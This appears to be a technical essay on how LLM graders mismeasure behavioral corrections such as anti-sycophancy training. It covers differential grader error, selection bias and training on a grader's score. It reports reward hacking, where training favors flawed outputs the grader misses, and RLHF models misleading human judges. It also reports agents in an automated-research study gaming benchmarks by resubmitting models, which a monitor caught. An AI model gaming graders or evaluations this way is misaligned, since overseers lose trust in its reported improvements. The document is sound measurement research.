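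Changing the estimator doesn't solve the problem when both models share one set of labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that any method that recovers the true change from a non-differential grader then has to divide by J. PPI++ becomes identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimator in this case, and is protected from a low J only when each model has its own labels.

The same paper tests this in simulations with a true difference of 5 points between two models. In one set, the grader's J was 0.30 for the first model and varied for the second. The shared correction became more biased as the gap in J grew. At a gap of 0.30, it was more biased than the flagged shares and less likely to give an interval containing the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed well throughout. The simulations set sensitivity equal to specificity, which is rarely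 true of real graders.

A difference in J between the models is a warning sign of differential error, but equal values don't rule it out. Suppose the grader's sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1.00 on the corrected model while its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.85. J is 0.85 for both models, but the share of the corrected model's outputs that the grader flags is 10 percentage points higher than it would have been with the old error rates, whatever the true rate of the behavior. This could easily happen if the corrected model's style pushed all of the grader's scores up slightly. A developer therefore has to compare the grader's sensitivity on the two models, and do the same for its specificity.

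### Why a correction can change the grader's errors

A grader's error rates can change when the mix of outputs changes, even if the grader treats each kind of output as before. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant sycophancy and 45% of subtle sycophancy. If 90% of the baseline's sycophantic replies are blatant, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90. If a correction leaves the overall rate unchanged but makes 70% of the sycophantic replies subtle, the sensitivity falls to 0.60. The developer would then see the 6-point fall shown in the table, even though sycophancy is as common as before. The correction did make it milder, which may be worth something.

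A correction can also change how the model writes, for instance by making replies shorter, cooler and more hedged. The baseline model might write "You're absolutely right", while the corrected model writes "There is a reasonable case for that view". If both replies endorse the same false claim, a grader that relies on explicit agreement will probably catch only the first.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a grader's verdicts on harmful content with human labels and sorts the 329 errors by apparent cause. The grader missed harmful content in 76 cases. Of these, 63 involved an educational or explanatory framing, and in another five a safety-minded framing may have masked harmful content that remained. Of the 233 false flags, 143 were reactions to particular words. A correction that taught a model to present the same harmful content as an explanation could therefore lower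 the grader's sensitivity, while one that made the model name dangers explicitly when refusing could lower the grader's specificity. Language models assigned these causes, and the two that did so independently agreed on 81% of errors. The counts also exclude outputs with the same framing that the grader judged correctly, so they can't be converted into error rates.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested the effect of such features by experiment. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one. For most of its 12 biases, a language model rewrites the pair so that the worse response has a cue that might impress a grader, such as greater length or a more confident tone, and the better response has less of it. A second model then removes pairs where the rewriting seems to have changed which response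 is better. The team measured how often a grader that had chosen correctly between the original responses switched to the worse one. These are the results for six cues and four of the 18 graders:

| Cue added to the worse response | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Prometheus-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 53.2% |
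| Assertive tone | 5.9% | 10.3% | 17.7% | 68.4% |
| Agreement with or flattery of the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 26.9% | 45.4% |
| Positive emotional tone | 5.5% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 51.4% |
| Specific-sounding detail | 1.7% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 68.6% |

Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for grading, did far worse than the general-purpose models. All four graders are now old, and current ones may be more robust.

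These percentages also overstate the effect of the cues, because some verdicts would change regardless of the rewriting. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to about 81.8%. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 766 and 303, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.5%. The cues therefore clearly biased Qwen3-8B, the weaker grader, but much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's switching could be instability.

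A grader for dispositions usually reads one output at a time, so a change of preference between two responses doesn't translate directly into a change in sensitivity or specificity. But seven of the graders were reward models, which score each response separately. Adding the cues narrowed the average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses for all seven, from 8.23 to 5.76 in one case and only from 9.15 to 8.54 in another. Score changes like these could move outputs across a cutoff.

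A grader's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of how easily these cues mislead it. Two of the reward models each chose correctly for about 83% of the original pairs, but the cues reversed 23.3% of one model's correct choices and 11.4% of the other's. A developer could find both graders equally accurate on a baseline's outputs, then get different estimates of the same correction's effect.

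Zhou and colleagues also trained graders to resist the cues. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of reversed choices from 26.9% to 10.8%, with almost no change in accuracy on the original pairs. However, the trained grader was more accurate with the cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). The extra training examples mostly attached cues to bad responses, so the grader may have learned to penalize the cues instead of ignoring them. A grader that penalizes length can distort a before-and-after comparison as much as one that rewards it.

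Keeping the grader and its prompt fixed doesn't prevent these distortions. Developers sometimes have a grader periodically rescore the same set of labeled outputs to check that it hasn't changed. As Li points out, this check can't detect errors the grader makes only on the new model's outputs, because those outputs aren't in the set.

### Successive versions of coding agents

Li measured how much differential error affects real comparisons, using agents that fix software bugs. The main study covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The submissions all use the same simple agent framework and differ mainly in the underlying model and its settings. For each of 250 issues, a grader saw the issue and an agent's patch (its proposed code change) and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The reference label was the recorded result of running the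 project's tests.

Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three graders completed the study (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol), which gives 60 comparisons, one for each grader and pair. A fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after about 87% of the patches, and Li reports its results separately.

Li counts a resolved issue as positive, so a false positive is a failed patch that the grader accepts. If failure were the behavior to detect, the same error would be a false negative. All three graders often made this error. For a typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

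GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. To check whether this was only because the agents failed on different issues, Li compared patches that failed on the same issue. The graders still accepted more of the failed patches from agents that solved more issues overall. After this adjustment, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its rate of false acceptance averaged 0.82 across the three graders. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. The graders also accepted more of the better agents' successful patches, but this difference was smaller, so J was lower for those agents.

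In 32 of the 60 comparisons, Li found a statistically detectable error shift. A simulated grader whose errors depended only on the issue and the true result produced such a shift in about 1% of comparisons. On average, the error shift favored the newer version by 6.8 points. Shrinkage offset about 4 points of this, leaving a net exaggeration of 2.8 points. In one comparison, an upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort configuration on a newer framework changed the true success rate by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4). GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

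Reusing the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. The graders' median J was only between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any shift in error rates by roughly three to five. Dividing by J also removed the shrinkage that had offset part of the exaggeration. Some of the increase would have occurred even without differential error, because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. Reuse increased the average error by a factor of about 1.7 for simulated graders with no differential error, compared with 5.2 for the real ones. It did much less harm with Claude Opus 5.5, raising the average error from 3.5 points to 5.2 on the patches that model graded.

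Other results from the same study are more favorable to graders. All three graders ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between their rankings and the tests. No grader confidently reversed the order of any of the 20 pairs. In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's verdicts and the tests led to different conclusions about whether the new version was significantly better. In eight of these, the verdicts showed a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in the other three they missed an improvement that the tests showed. With a simulated non-differential grader, the conclusions would have differed in about 33% of comparisons instead of 18%.

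That last result probably occurred because the differential error was usually in the same direction as the real change. Most of the newer versions were at least slightly better, and the graders favored better agents, so the error shift offset the shrinkage and made real improvements easier to detect. Comparisons before and after a behavioral correction may not have this advantage. If the graders find a corrected model's outputs more convincing whether or not the behavior is gone, the error shift will favor failed corrections as much as successful ones.

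The cause of the pattern in the coding results is unclear. Stronger agents may write more persuasive summaries, but this can't explain the pattern because graders in the main study saw only the patch. Li also tested the effect of summaries directly by showing graders the same patches alone, with the agent's own final message, or with that agent's message about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect, although smaller effects are possible.

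Errors in the reference labels could also explain the pattern if the tests reject good patches more often for better agents. GPT-5.5, which saw the project's official fix but not the test result, disputed the label of 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the graders had accepted. It disputed labels no more often for better agents, which suggests that bad labels don't explain the pattern. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the graders, and no person has checked the patches yet. Li's code and individual verdicts are private, so other researchers can't reanalyze them.

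A follow-up used eight agents built with a different framework, OpenHands, and found the same relationship between success and false acceptance, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. It used the same 250 issues and the same graders, so it is better evidence that the relationship holds across frameworks than that it holds for other kinds of task.

Differential error was less widespread when graders judged web agents. Li reanalyzed AgentRewardBench, in which experts had labeled 1,106 runs by four agents. Li detected differential error in only five of the 14 language-model graders, and an error shift in 10 of 90 comparisons. The direction of the errors was similar, however. All 14 graders and a rule-based one accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, and accepted failed runs by Llama 3.3, the least successful,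 less often.

### A reversal caused by the rubric

Li also graded conversations from τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent plays a customer-service worker who follows a company policy and changes records in a database. The benchmark counts an attempt as successful if the database ends in the right state. On its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. But by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, GPT-4o was 17.8 points better, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

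Much of this reversal seems to come from one policy rule, which forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke the rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, while GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. The benchmark doesn't check this rule, but the grader, GPT-6 Sol, had to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations across the retail and airline tasks, and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. Most rejections of Claude's conversations didn't cite the rule, so it may not explain the whole gap.

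GPT-6 Sol was arguably right by the standard in its prompt. The error arose because the prompt and the reference labels defined success differently, and the two agents differed in a habit that only one definition covered. The same could happen with a disposition such as sycophancy. Suppose the grader's rubric counts praise as sycophancy, while human annotators only look at whether the model endorses a false claim. If a correction removes the praise but not the endorsements, the grader will measure a large improvement and the annotators will measure none. The developer has to decide which definition is right before calibrating the grader, because calibrating it against labels for the wrong behavior wouldn't help.

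The other three graders chose the right agent on the retail tasks but exaggerated the gap, putting it between 11.3 and 21.1 points. Their errors ran in the opposite direction to GPT-6 Sol's, so accepting a conversation only when at least three of the four graders accepted it reduced the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points. On the coding tasks, where the graders mostly favored the same agents, a majority vote still had a detectable error shift in 11 of the 20 pairs.

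### Two models on biology questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a reversal on a much simpler task. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The questions have known answers, so the graders' results can be compared with the models' true accuracies.

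On biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of +0.048. Mistral Large's verdicts gave these results:

| | Estimated difference, Gemma 3 minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by the grader | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's calibration for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
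| PPI++, with separate calibration | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The uncorrected verdicts and the shared calibration both favored Qwen with high confidence, although Gemma 3 was more accurate. The error came mainly from a difference in sensitivity, which here is the share of correct answers that the grader marks as correct. Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. At Gemma 3's true accuracy, that gap alone would lower its measured score by about 18.5 points, far more than its real lead. Gemma 4 31B had a similar gap as a grader and also favored Qwen, with a measured difference of −0.115.

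PPI++ with separate labels correctly estimated the direction of the difference but overestimated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. Separate calibration with the Rogan-Gladen estimator avoided a confident mistake only because its interval covered most of the possible range. Biology was the worst of the four subjects tested, and the grader's J for Gemma 3 was close to zero, so no method could have learned much from its verdicts on that model.

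Results on mathematics were less extreme but probably more relevant to an ordinary comparison. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of +0.003. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for their difference included zero, so a developer might have considered it safe to share one calibration. The shared calibration moved the measured difference in accuracy from −0.046 to −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. An error shift too small to detect in the calibration set therefore created a false difference between the models.

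In engineering, Gemma 4 31B's verdicts gave almost exactly the true difference of +0.012, but only because the grader underestimated both models by about the same amount. Mistral Large's verdicts on the same answers gave +0.093. A correct result for one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that the grader will measure the difference correctly for the next pair.

### From correctness to dispositions

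Both studies grade correctness or task success, not dispositions, and neither compares a model before and after a behavioral correction. They show that a fixed grader's errors can vary substantially between models, but not how much a correction against sycophancy or deception would change those errors.

Grader error could differ less between a corrected model and its baseline than between Gemma 3 and Qwen. A corrected model usually shares most of its training with its baseline, so the two may write more alike. If the correction changes only a few replies, the grader sees mostly similar outputs. But retraining against sycophancy directly changes the praise, agreement and tone that a grader may use as evidence, and there are more borderline outputs whose grades style could affect.

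*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it tests graders that detect harmful outputs. It finds that graders validated on one model's outputs are less accurate on other models and on models with added defenses, and attributes this to differences in language. Accuracy depended heavily on the combination of model and attack (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards), and many graders did little better than chance. Adding a defense resembles making a correction, so developers have reason to expect differential error when they measure a correction's effect. But attacks can produce strange or garbled text that an ordinary test of sycophancy would not, so grader errors may be worse in this study than in such a test.

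Without labels for the corrected model, a developer can still calculate how much the grader's errors would have to change to explain the result. Suppose the baseline's true rate is 20% and the flagged share falls from 22% to 13.5%. If the true rate and specificity stayed the same, sensitivity would have to drop from 0.90 to 0.475. Better specificity couldn't explain the fall by itself, because the grader would still flag 18% of outputs even with no false flags. If the flagged share fell only from 22% to 20%, a drop in sensitivity to 0.80 or a rise in specificity to 0.975 would be enough. Li and the MMLU-Pro study found larger differences than these between models, so a measured fall of two points is weak evidence that the behavior became less common, however many outputs the developer grades.

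## When a correction is trained or selected on the grader's score

Grader errors can differ between the baseline and the corrected model even when the developer uses the grader only to measure the result. The problem is usually worse when the grader's score also helped produce the corrected model. The developer might pick the best-scoring of many candidate corrections, filter flagged outputs from the training data, or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. In each case, an output counts as a success if it shows the behavior but the grader misses it, so the process favors such outputs as well as clean ones, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

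### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a developer tries 150 candidate corrections and grades 400 outputs from each, and the grader would flag 20% of every candidate's outputs in an unlimited sample. The standard error of each measured rate is then 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 150 measured rates will be about 2.6 standard errors below 20%, or about 15%, even though that candidate is no better than the others. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten to 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

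Grading a fresh sample of the winner's outputs removes this bias, because the sampling luck doesn't carry over. It doesn't remove errors that the grader makes consistently on that candidate's outputs. Suppose candidates differ in their true effect, in the grader's consistent error on their outputs, and in sampling luck, and that each of these independently moves the flagged share by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 150 would then look about 9 points better than the average candidate, with about 3 points from each source. A fresh sample would reduce this to about 6 points, and only half of that would be real improvement.

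Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that repeatedly fine-tunes a model to remove a fault such as sycophancy. It ran 30 iterations and adjusted the training settings based on earlier results, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. They picked the best iterations using one set of questions, then tested them on kinds of question not used in training. For sycophancy, the failure rate on these new questions was 5.3%.

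New questions guard against a lucky result on the old ones, but the same grader judged both sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used an existing sycophancy benchmark, on which the score fell from 68% to 42% (lower is better). This is good evidence that the correction had a real effect. The 42% is still far above 5.3%, but the benchmark has different questions, so the gap may not be due to grader error.

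### Filtering training data

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 replies from a baseline that is sycophantic 20% of the time, removes those that the grader flags, and trains the model on the rest. As in an earlier example, the grader catches 95% of blatant sycophancy and 45% of subtle sycophancy, and 90% of the sycophantic replies are blatant. With a specificity of 0.95, the filter has this effect:

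| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean replies | 800 | 760 |
| Blatantly sycophantic replies | 180 | 9 |
| Subtly sycophantic replies | 20 | 11 |

The filter works well, since only 2.6% of the remaining replies are sycophantic. But 55% of those are subtle, compared with 10% before filtering. If the retrained model reproduced this mix exactly, the grader's sensitivity would be 0.68 instead of 0.90. After a second round of filtering, 93% of the remaining sycophantic replies would be subtle.

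The filter also removes 40 clean replies. If the grader tends to flag warm replies as flattery by mistake, many of these 40 will be warm, and the retrained model will write fewer warm replies. The grader will then wrongly flag fewer replies, and the measured rate will fall further without any change in sycophancy.

Filtering puts only limited pressure on the grader, because it can only choose among outputs that a model already produces, but it can still leave part of a behavior untouched. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method that kept the 10% of prompts that drew the most misaligned responses, rewrote those responses, and trained the model on the rewrites. If a grader ranks the prompts, those whose bad responses it misses will rarely be included in the training. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards), this method left a failure rate of 12.7%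 on new kinds of prompt, against a goal of 5%. The team blames the fixed way of generating prompts and the mix of training data, not the grader.

### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is the grader's verdict, a sycophantic response that the grader passes earns as much as an honest one. Training can therefore reduce the behavior, make the grader miss more of it, or do both. In this invented example, the true rate falls from 20% to 15%, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and specificity stays at 0.95:

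| Share of all outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 20% | 15% |
| Behavior present and flagged | 18% | 4.5% |
| Behavior present but missed | 2% | 10.5% |
| Behavior absent but flagged | 4% | 4.25% |
| Total flagged | 22% | 8.75% |

The measured rate falls by 13.25 points, but the real improvement is 5 points. The decomposition of a measured change attributes 4.25 of those 13.25 points to the real improvement and 9 to the error shift. Adjusting both measured rates with the baseline's sensitivity and specificity would overstate the improvement further, because the corrected model's estimated rate would be 4.4%. The share of outputs in which the grader misses the behavior has grown fivefold.

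A developer can track this last quantity if a better check is available. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a grader's verdict as its only reward. They define the exploitation rate of a pattern as the share of outputs that fit the pattern, are wrong according to a hidden checker, and are accepted by the grader. These outputs correspond to missed cases of a disposition, so the exploitation rates of all patterns would add up to roughly the "present but missed" row.

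To predict which pattern a model would exploit first, the team multiplied how often the model produced each pattern before training by how often the grader wrongly accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 training runs with seven graders, and the pattern with the highest product came first in all 12. The pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. A weakness in the grader therefore matters little if the model never produces an output that benefits from it. This is also why the model doesn't need to intend to exploit the grader, since training only has to reinforce something the model already does occasionally.

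A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared two related graders on hard problems, and the more accurate one (0.98 against 0.93) was exploited in all three runs, while the other was exploited in one. But the team made exploitation much more likely by adding the exploiting patterns to the model's training data. They had to add them because the patterns were so rare in the original model (19 of 174,760 responses), and in runs without the addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

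Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where most honest attempts fail and a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. This is somewhat reassuring for dispositions, because most models can easily write a reply that isn't sycophantic and earn the full reward for it. The danger is probably greater when developers combine the grader's score with a reward for pleasing users, because the highest total may then go to replies that flatter the user in a way the grader doesn't recognize.

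### Two studies of graders as rewards

The invented example assumes that missed cases become more common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with Jev, a commercial safety grader that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and gave responses to harmful prompts a higher reward when Jev returned a lower probability of harm.

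Developers often send a cheap grader's uncertain verdicts to a stronger grader, so the worst errors are harmful responses that the cheap grader passes with confidence. Lee, Moon and colleagues call these confident misses and set the confidence threshold at 0.93. Before training, they tested the grader Jev on human-labeled responses. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

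During training, two other graders scored the responses for measurement only. The team tracked confident misses both as a share of harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. These shares can move in opposite directions. In the invented example, if the true rate had fallen to 2% instead of 15%, the grader would still have missed 70% of the behavior, but missed cases would have fallen from 2% of outputs to 1.4%.

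Something like this happened with Jev. According to the main reference grader, confident misses fell as a share of all responses in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In one run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. But they rose as a share of the remaining harmful responses in most comparisons, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. The improvement was real, but Jev's readings would have overstated its relative size.

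The result depended on the form of the reward. When the team converted Jev's probability to a pass or fail, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the training. It is unclear why confident misses rose. In 92% of groups, all eight responses received the same pass-or-fail reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The remaining groups produced unusually large training signals.

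Two people then labeled 200 responses from the end of two runs. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but the main reference grader labeled unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label, with an interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. The level of confident misses measured by the reference graders was therefore seven to nine times too high. That level may still have fallen during training, as their labels indicated, but the audit covered only the end of training and can't confirm the trend.

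In total, ten confidently passed responses were harmful according to the annotators' final labels. GPT-4o-mini, the grader the team had used for uncertain verdicts, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. With only ten cases, catching one is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 45%. The labels are also doubtful, because the annotators agreed only weakly (kappa was 0.21) and never both labeled a confident miss as harmful. Either the graders share a serious weakness or many of these responses are borderline, and the audit is too small to show which.

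Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clearer failure in a study of general response quality. Their gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller graders to imitate its scores. Some of these graders reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one immediately. The team then used the graders' scores as rewards to train three models, and had the gold standard score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

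Before they were used as rewards, the largest grader without reasoning and a smaller one with reasoning agreed with the gold standard about equally well, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.88 and 0.86. Models trained with the non-reasoning graders eventually got almost perfect scores from their own grader but falling scores from the gold standard. Models trained with the reasoning graders got high scores from both.

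The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the models behind the second result's apparent success and found that it consistently earned its scores without doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the gold standard's prompt several times, but it still didn't detect the problem. The same model won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, a different format and a different grader (GPT-4.1). Two other models trained in the same way did much worse there, so the failure doesn't always transfer.

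The gold standard may have failed as a check partly because the small graders had learned from its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without that reasoning, the models trained with those graders no longer scored well with the gold standard. Imitation may therefore pass on a grader's blind spots along with its judgment. A developer who trains a cheap grader on an expensive grader's reasoning, then uses the expensive one as an independent test, should expect the test to miss some of the same things.

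### Training on human approval

People can also become less accurate judges of a model trained to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is designed to approximate human ratings. People had a few minutes per answer to judge whether the model was right, before and after its training. The model's accuracy barely changed, but people's error rate on questions about a long passage rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming problems, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

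Later work has weakened this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could mainly learn to sound correct.

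Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the short passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The cut passages were therefore probably not the only cause of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their rerun suggests that this incentive matters less when the model can earn the reward by answering correctly, which fits the finding that small models exploited graders only on hard mathematics problems.

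### Safeguards in Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study with an unusually large amount of selection and several safeguards against it. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to correct ten faults in small models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents trained a model with each method for about half an hour, saw its scores, and tried again. The number of methods per fault ranged from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy.

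Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean:

overall score = (gap closed on benchmark 1 × … × gap closed on benchmark *k*)^(1/*k*)

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 50% of the gap on all three gets 50% by either measure. Under the geometric mean, an agent therefore can't score well by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark while leaving another unimproved. In a separate test, methods chosen on a single benchmark didn't generalize.

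The geometric mean helps most when the benchmarks have different errors. If one grader scored all of them and overrated a certain style, a method that produced this style could raise every score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a mixture of scorers, some of which apply fixed rules instead of using a language model, so their errors are less likely to coincide.

The second safeguard was a hidden benchmark, stored where the agents had no permission to read it. The top method for each of the ten faults beat the baseline on this benchmark. If the methods had no effect, all ten would win by chance about once in a thousand times. But the researchers then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen methods' scores on it are subject to selection bias.

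They therefore ran separate audits with Petri and did not use the results to select anything. The chosen methods beat the baseline for almost every fault and conversation length. This is fairly strong evidence that the improvements were not just luck or overfitting to the benchmarks. It is weaker evidence of how large the improvements were, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the user and graded the conversations.

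Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' best score is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the overall score is about 3.5 points, assuming four benchmarks with about 200 test examples each and a baseline score near 50%. The best of 150 equally good methods would then score about 9 points too high.

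The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods were not equally good and the agents tested them on the same examples. A bias of nine points would hardly change the result for deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap, but it would be a large part of the 26% closed for sycophancy. Some agents deliberately used the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating methods that a monitor caught, and one of the 26 reached the top three for its fault.

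Selecting on a score can also degrade abilities that the score doesn't measure. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but with these sample sizes, only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points would have counted as significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was significant, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

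In a later experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores to choose among more than 50 attempts. The chosen attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Because the team used Petri to select the attempt instead of keeping it as a held-out test, the 65% is much weaker evidence than the audit results for the small models.

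### When a second grader has the same blind spots

A held-out test can use new questions, a new grader or both. New questions reveal whether a correction works only on the old ones, but they can't reveal behavior that the grader fails to recognize on any question. A new grader can, to the extent that its errors are different. The next table applies three possible second graders to the earlier reward example, in which the true rate fell by 5 points and the first grader measured a fall of 13.25. All three have a specificity of 0.95:

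| Second grader | Before training | After training | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly what the first grader misses | 22% | 8.75% | 13.25 points |
| Catches half of what the first grader misses, and everything it catches | 23% | 14% | 9 points |
| Misses a random 10% of the behavior | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 points |

A second grader that misses the same cases as the first gives exactly the same false result. One that detects half of the cases the first misses still overstates the improvement by 4 points. Only the grader whose errors are unrelated to the first's is non-differential, meaning that its error rates are the same before and after the correction, and it slightly understates the change.

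Real graders seem closer to the middle row than to the last. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed before training, two other safety graders also confidently missed about half: Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If errors were independent, Lee, Moon and colleagues would have expected Llama Guard 3 to miss only about three. The overlap may be greater after training, because training rewards whatever the first grader misses, and some of that will be hard for any grader to catch.

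A second grader is still worth using because it can cast doubt on the first. If the training grader shows a fall of 13 points and another shows 4, the developer has good reason to suspect the first result. If both show 13, the improvement may be real or the graders may share an error. When no executable test can settle which, people have to label some of the outputs that the graders did not flag, since any cases they missed are among those outputs.

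The second grader also stops being an independent check once its results influence the correction. If a developer discards a correction because the second grader scores it poorly, and keeps trying until one scores well with both graders, the final model will have been selected on both graders' scores. Its remaining faults will tend to be ones that neither grader detects.

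## Checking a measured change with human-labeled samples

If the graders may share an error, people have to label some outputs from both models. Labels are expensive, so the developer should first remove every error they can through careful planning, then use the labels for the rest.

### A paired comparison, step by step

A comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the situations, the rubric and the cutoff before seeing any results, and use them for both models. The difference between the two rates then can't come from one model having had harder situations.
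2. Sample new outputs from both models with the same settings. This removes the sampling luck that helped the correction win if the developer chose it for its score.
3. Grade all the outputs with one version of the grader, in random order and without the models' names. This keeps changes in the grader over time, and any preference for a name, from affecting one model more than the other.
4. Draw a random sample of situations and have people label both models' outputs in each, without knowing which model wrote an output or what the grader decided. This makes it possible to remove the grader's errors, including those that differ between the models.
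5. Subtract the baseline's result from the corrected model's in each situation, and average the differences. This removes the noise that comes from some situations being harder than others for both models.
6. Report the average difference with an interval, so that readers don't mistake the remaining noise for an effect.

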